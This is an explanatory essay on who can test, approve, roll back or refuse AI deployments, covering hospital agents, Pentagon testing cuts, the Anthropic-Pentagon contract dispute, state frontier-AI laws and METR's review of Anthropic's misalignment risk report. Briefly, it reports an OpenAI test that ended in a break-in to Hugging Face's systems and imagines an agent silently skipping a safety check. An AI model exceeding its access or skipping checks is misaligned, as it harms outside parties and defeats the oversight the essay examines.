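The FDA asks manufacturers whether their change control plans include criteria for rollback, or returning to an earlier version. To roll back an agent, the hospital would need to keep the old instructions, tool versions, settings and memory, as well as access to the old model. It would need the old memory because the new version may have saved bad advice in the agent's notes, which the old version would then read and follow.

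A rollback, like cancelling the agent's login, doesn't repair what the agent has already done. Suppose the new version updates 600 computers over three days before anyone notices that it has been skipping a safety check. Switching back to the old model might take a minute, but staff would then need a record of which version changed which computers, and a saved copy of each computer's earlier state. Restoring those copies could delete files that nurses had saved since, and would reopen the security holes that the updates had closed. It might be safer to leave the updates in place and run the skipped check on all 600 computers.

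The hospital can delay irreversible actions, for example by holding the agent's emails for an hour, so that a rollback can still stop them.

The hospital may also lose the old version, because a provider can retire a remote model and the hospital can't keep a copy. The hospital's approval of that version is then useless, however good the evidence was. If the provider gave 60 days' notice, the eight-week shadow trial of a replacement would leave four days for all the other stages combined.

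The hospital can ask for longer notice in its contract, with a period when both versions are available. It can test a second provider's model in advance, though it would then have to keep retesting two models. It could also use a model whose weights it can download and run itself, which nobody else can retire or quietly change. If none of these is possible, the agent should lose its authority on the day the approved model becomes unavailable, and the administrators should install the updates until a replacement passes the tests.

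## Who can refuse deployment, and what does refusal cost?

The hospital can switch off its agent when the approved model disappears. Its administrators decide what runs on its computers, and its own patients are the ones at risk. Refusing is harder for someone who would lose money or a career by doing so.

### Builder, tester, approver and the party who bears the harm

Every deployment has a builder who makes the system, a tester who finds out how well it works, an approver who decides whether to deploy it, and people who bear the harm if it fails. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

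| Role | Army vehicle | AI model on general sale | AI model used inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | The contractor | The developer | The developer |
| Tester | The Army's operational test agency, overseen by the Director | Mostly the developer, with outsiders it invites | Mostly the developer |
| Approver | A Pentagon official | The developer for release, then each customer for its own use | The developer |
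| Who bears the harm | Soldiers, and civilians near the fighting | Customers and outsiders | The developer, and outsiders if the model reaches their systems |

The Army can decline delivery of a bad vehicle, demand repairs or cancel the programme. The contractor then loses money, which gives it a reason to fix the faults. The Army loses too, since it has already paid for years of development and its troops must keep using the old vehicle. Weinberger wrote off about $1.8 billion when he cancelled the Sergeant York, and many officials would rather accept a flawed gun than explain such a loss.

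An AI developer that holds back a model gives up revenue and may lose customers to a rival. The developer also decides when to stop holding back. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026 and judged a few weeks later that its safeguards were good enough. A customer can decline to buy, but this protects only that customer. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran the test that ended with a break-in to Hugging Face's systems.

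The military buyer isn't neutral either, because it asked for the weapon and wants it to work. But its own troops will depend on it, so the buyer has a strong reason to care about failures that would hurt them. It has less reason to care about civilians near the target, who have no role in the purchase. The legal review partly makes up for this.

Separating the tester from the builder helps only if the tester has enough staff, can see the evidence, and can report bad news safely. The Pentagon is a useful recent case because its testers lost most of their staff while the law on independent testing barely changed.

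### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Director's office because the armed services were judging their own weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the posts were filled at the time.

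GAO published its audit of the results in June 2026. The office had 45 authorised posts by January 2026, but the recovery was uneven. The cyber programme had 9 posts, compared with 10 before the cuts, while the land warfare group had 5 of its original 19.

The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes had finished their tests, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 weapons escaped testing.

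Each employee has more to do, even though the list is shorter. The office had about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and about 3.8 afterwards, using the January figure of 45 posts. This is only a rough measure, because the posts include administrative staff and leave out military staff. The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months when the office's support contract stopped.

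Scanlon reports that the reorganisation also removed the office's senior deputy directors, whose standing was roughly equal to a two-star general's. Lower-ranking employees took on those duties on top of their existing work. Rank matters because a general who runs an aircraft programme can more easily ignore a junior analyst who thinks the aircraft doesn't work.

Coverage is thinnest on the middle-tier pathway, which the services use for faster prototyping and fielding. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, or 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to do more of this work. The office's staff feared the services could choose this pathway to avoid operational and live-weapon tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the Director to oversee these programmes.

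Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and help the Pentagon field weapons faster. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes. But in an August 2026 letter, Senator Warren and other members of the armed services committees complained that the Pentagon had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Congress had also ordered a report on how the changes affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

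The staff warned GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". They have an interest in the test office's budget, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because weapons take years to reach service and few of the effects would be visible after one year. A smaller test office would also be less likely to find and record the faults.

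The Director can still refuse to approve a test plan for a major weapon, and full production must still wait for the test. But an office with this legal power can lose much of its ability to judge when to use it, because someone has to read the plan closely enough to notice that the test is too easy.

### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon has had similar problems with the staff meant to keep its AI safe and lawful. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads AI adoption and also oversees whether the armed forces follow the department's AI ethics principles. A "Responsible AI" division helps with this oversight. By February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October 2026 findings. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

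The department's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out what others were doing. The council has met again since, but it has no charter specifying its duties or how often it must meet.

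In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of work in a 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both.

GAO also asked ten military organisations about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives several of the answers:

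| Question about the system | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of its requirements match the responsible-AI principles? | Not given | 4 | Not given |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The Pentagon had at least 378 uses of AI, so ten cases can't show how common these problems are. The survey ended in August 2025, and some offices may have improved since. Still, three of the ten respondents didn't know whether someone would monitor the system, and anyone approving a system should know that.

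The responsible-AI staff seem to have little power to stop a deployment. According to GAO, the central office issues guidance and each part of the armed forces carries it out. The division is expected to assess AI rigorously while also speeding its adoption and reducing policy barriers. These goals can be compatible, since troops are more likely to use software they trust, but they conflict when an assessment goes badly.

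In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its AI office from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office work much faster. The Under Secretary also became responsible for removing obstacles to AI.

### The January 2026 strategy and the waiver board

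The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Hegseth. The memorandum orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and treats military AI as a race won by speed. Several of its orders affect who can refuse a deployment.

The AI office must arrange for the armed forces to get the newest models within 30 days of public release, and the ability to meet this deadline becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Thirty days is long enough for thousands of automated tests but would be too short for even the hospital's eight-week shadow trial. A tester who asks for more time would therefore make the department miss its target.

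The strategy lists testing and certification, along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring, among the "blockers" to eliminate when they hold up experiments and fielding. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth later called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

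Title 10 requires a major weapon to finish operational testing before full production, so the board can't waive that rule. But much of what applies to AI is only department policy, including the manual on testing AI-enabled systems and the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of both. The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has waived any part of them.

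The Under Secretary now runs the board, supervises the AI office and its responsible-AI staff, and is one of three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before development. These roles could conflict. The Under Secretary could still refuse a bad weapon, but also receives monthly reports on how fast projects are moving.

The strategy also changes how officials judge success. They must measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine future funding. A measure of mission impact could include failures, but the strategy doesn't call for a separate count of them.

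Another weakness of gates based on policy is that the executive branch can loosen them without a vote in Congress, as President Trump's June 2026 order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 shows. The Senate committee's plan to put the senior review into law would also prevent the board from changing it.

### The case for speed

The argument for moving faster is serious. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO expects that average to rise because several programmes have delayed important steps without changing their delivery dates. A vehicle designed to a 2014 specification might face drones in 2026 that its designers did not anticipate.

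People can die while they wait for equipment. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 vehicles built to survive mines and roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not start buying such vehicles in large numbers until 2007. In the meantime, many troops travelled in Humvees, whose flat undersides gave poor protection against blasts from below.

Hegseth made the general argument in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon spends money on something that turns out badly. Operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die, for example because they lack something they need. On this view, a cautious buyer protects its own record by putting soldiers at greater risk.

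A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a new jammer would save b lives a month, and a full test would delay it by t months. The test has a probability p of finding a serious fault, which would otherwise cost h lives. Waiting for the test makes sense if:

p × h > b × t

If a jammer would save three lives a month, delaying it for a six-month test would lead to 18 deaths. If the test has a 20% chance of finding a fault that would lead to 40 deaths, it would save 8 lives on average, so the Army should send the jammer now and test it in use. But if testers could do the same job in two months, the delay would lead to 6 deaths, and the Army should wait.

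The case may be stronger for AI than for vehicles. Security authorisation is so slow that a model may be several versions old by the time anyone can use it. The old model may make more mistakes and be easier to trick, so it isn't necessarily safer. Software is also easy to correct, and the strategy calls for users' feedback within days and frequent updates. Anthropic and OpenAI find some of their models' problems in a similar way, through real use.

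But under the strategy, the department must also treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", which amounts to assuming that b × t is always larger in the formula. That may be true of a chatbot that drafts memos but not of an agent that helps choose targets, so it makes little sense to settle the question for every system in advance.

### What less testing would and wouldn't speed up

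The formula requires an estimate of p, the chance that a test would find a serious fault. Testers are best placed to make that estimate. An official who wants the jammer quickly will tend to underestimate p, and there are now fewer independent staff to disagree.

Hegseth's two kinds of risk also overlap. If the Pentagon buys a radio that doesn't work, it loses only money if someone finds the fault before a battle, but otherwise the fault endangers troops. A documented fault does less harm than an undocumented one because commanders can plan around it, for instance by carrying a second radio. The Pentagon could therefore field a weapon early and still test it thoroughly, so that its users know its weaknesses.

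Testing may not be the main cause of delay. GAO found that 18 of 40 middle-tier programmes between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and it regards overly optimistic schedules as a persistent problem. A programme that starts with an engine that does not yet work will be late even if nobody tests the finished aircraft. In a December 2025 audit of testing policy, GAO concluded that wider use of leading companies' practices, such as repeated testing, could help make purchases faster and more efficient.

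The Marines' vehicles fit this pattern. Officials took two years to decide to buy them in quantity, and operational testing did not cause the delay. The urgent pathway already lets the Pentagon postpone some tests when troops face an immediate threat. An exception for real emergencies seems easier to defend than a general presumption against delay.

### Who sets the conditions of use

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about who may set conditions on a system once it is good enough to use. In a weapons review, the state's lawyers set those conditions, but Anthropic wanted to set two of them by contract.

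Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The January strategy required AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
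|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demands that the company accept all lawful uses by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 28 August | News reports describe a California ruling that a parallel designation was unlawful |
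| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Pentagon holds that the law and the government should decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. One argument for this is that elected officials, unlike a company's managers, answer to voters for a war. Judge Gregory Katsas also wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A model's developer can retrain it or change its filters after delivery, whereas a missile's manufacturer can't make it refuse a target once it has been delivered.

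Anthropic did not want its products used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In its request for a rehearing, it argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The California judge had called the parallel designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

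A practical reason to let a developer set some limits is that it may know better than the buyer where its model fails, just as a crane's manufacturer knows how much the crane can lift. "Any lawful use" is a loose limit for autonomous weapons, because no treaty bans them as a class and the main American policy is under revision.

The crane argument supports Anthropic's two conditions to different degrees. If the limit on autonomous warfare rests on the model's reliability, testers could in principle show that the model had become reliable enough. Mass surveillance would be objectionable even if the model never made a mistake, so no test could settle the dispute over it. That dispute is about what the state should do, and it seems better for Congress to resolve it than a supplier or a procurement office.

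The two rulings concern different legal powers, so the California decision did not prevent the Washington court from backing the Pentagon. The Pentagon may continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. By then, the court had apparently not decided whether to rehear it.

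Anthropic's refusal was expensive, and it did not stop the military from using AI for the purposes Anthropic objected to. By May, the Pentagon had approved eight suppliers of frontier models for its most classified networks. When a buyer can choose among several suppliers and puts the same term in every contract, one supplier's refusal mostly moves the work to another supplier. Refusing would have much more effect if the other suppliers also refused, or if the refusing supplier's condition were written into law.

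### What outsiders can make a developer disclose

In commercial AI, the law gives outsiders more information than power to stop a release. Three American states have passed laws on large developers of frontier models, and none requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model. The table compares these laws with two gates that can hold a system back.

| Law | What the developer must do | What must happen before wider deployment |
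|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and respect protections for whistleblowers | No state approval |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No state approval |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | No state approval |
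| California's rules on driverless cars | Complete test miles and describe the safety case | The DMV must issue a permit, which it can later restrict |
| Section 4171 of Title 10, for major weapons | Complete operational testing under a plan the Director has approved | Congress must have the Director's report |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer might worry more about bad publicity, or about how customers and insurers respond.

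The Illinois audits could add a lot, because the other two laws mostly rely on developers to describe themselves. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these companies. But an annual audit isn't a deployment gate, because a company that releases a model every two months could release six between audits.

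Disclosure can reveal that a developer's evidence is weak. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

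This agreement is worrying because, if limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk will rise as the models improve, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could publish its doubts, but it could not make Anthropic withdraw a model, run another test or hire more people to monitor its systems. Similarly, the Pentagon's test director can only report the results after a test. But that report goes to Congress, which can refuse to pay for a weapon that tests badly, while Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about a critical review of the company.

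### Powers to stop a release

A law that let the government block dangerous models would have to specify who must prove what. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

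The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators think a new model has a one in ten chance of helping someone cause a catastrophe within a year. The government would struggle to show a court that one was imminent, so the company could release the model. If the DMV had similar doubts about a driverless car company, it could refuse the permit until it had better evidence.

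The leaked draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law removed the states' disclosure rules and set a very high standard for blocking a model, outsiders could have less information and hardly any more power.

There are good reasons to limit a power to stop releases. Officials could be slow, as they are with security authorisations, and a delay could keep a useful model from hospitals or from people repairing security holes. They could also use the power to punish a company they disliked, as the California judge thought the Pentagon had done with its buying power. A fairer approval process would have published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a quick appeal. The developer would have to supply the evidence, because it has the model and the test records. Someone the developer doesn't employ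 would decide whether the evidence was good enough.
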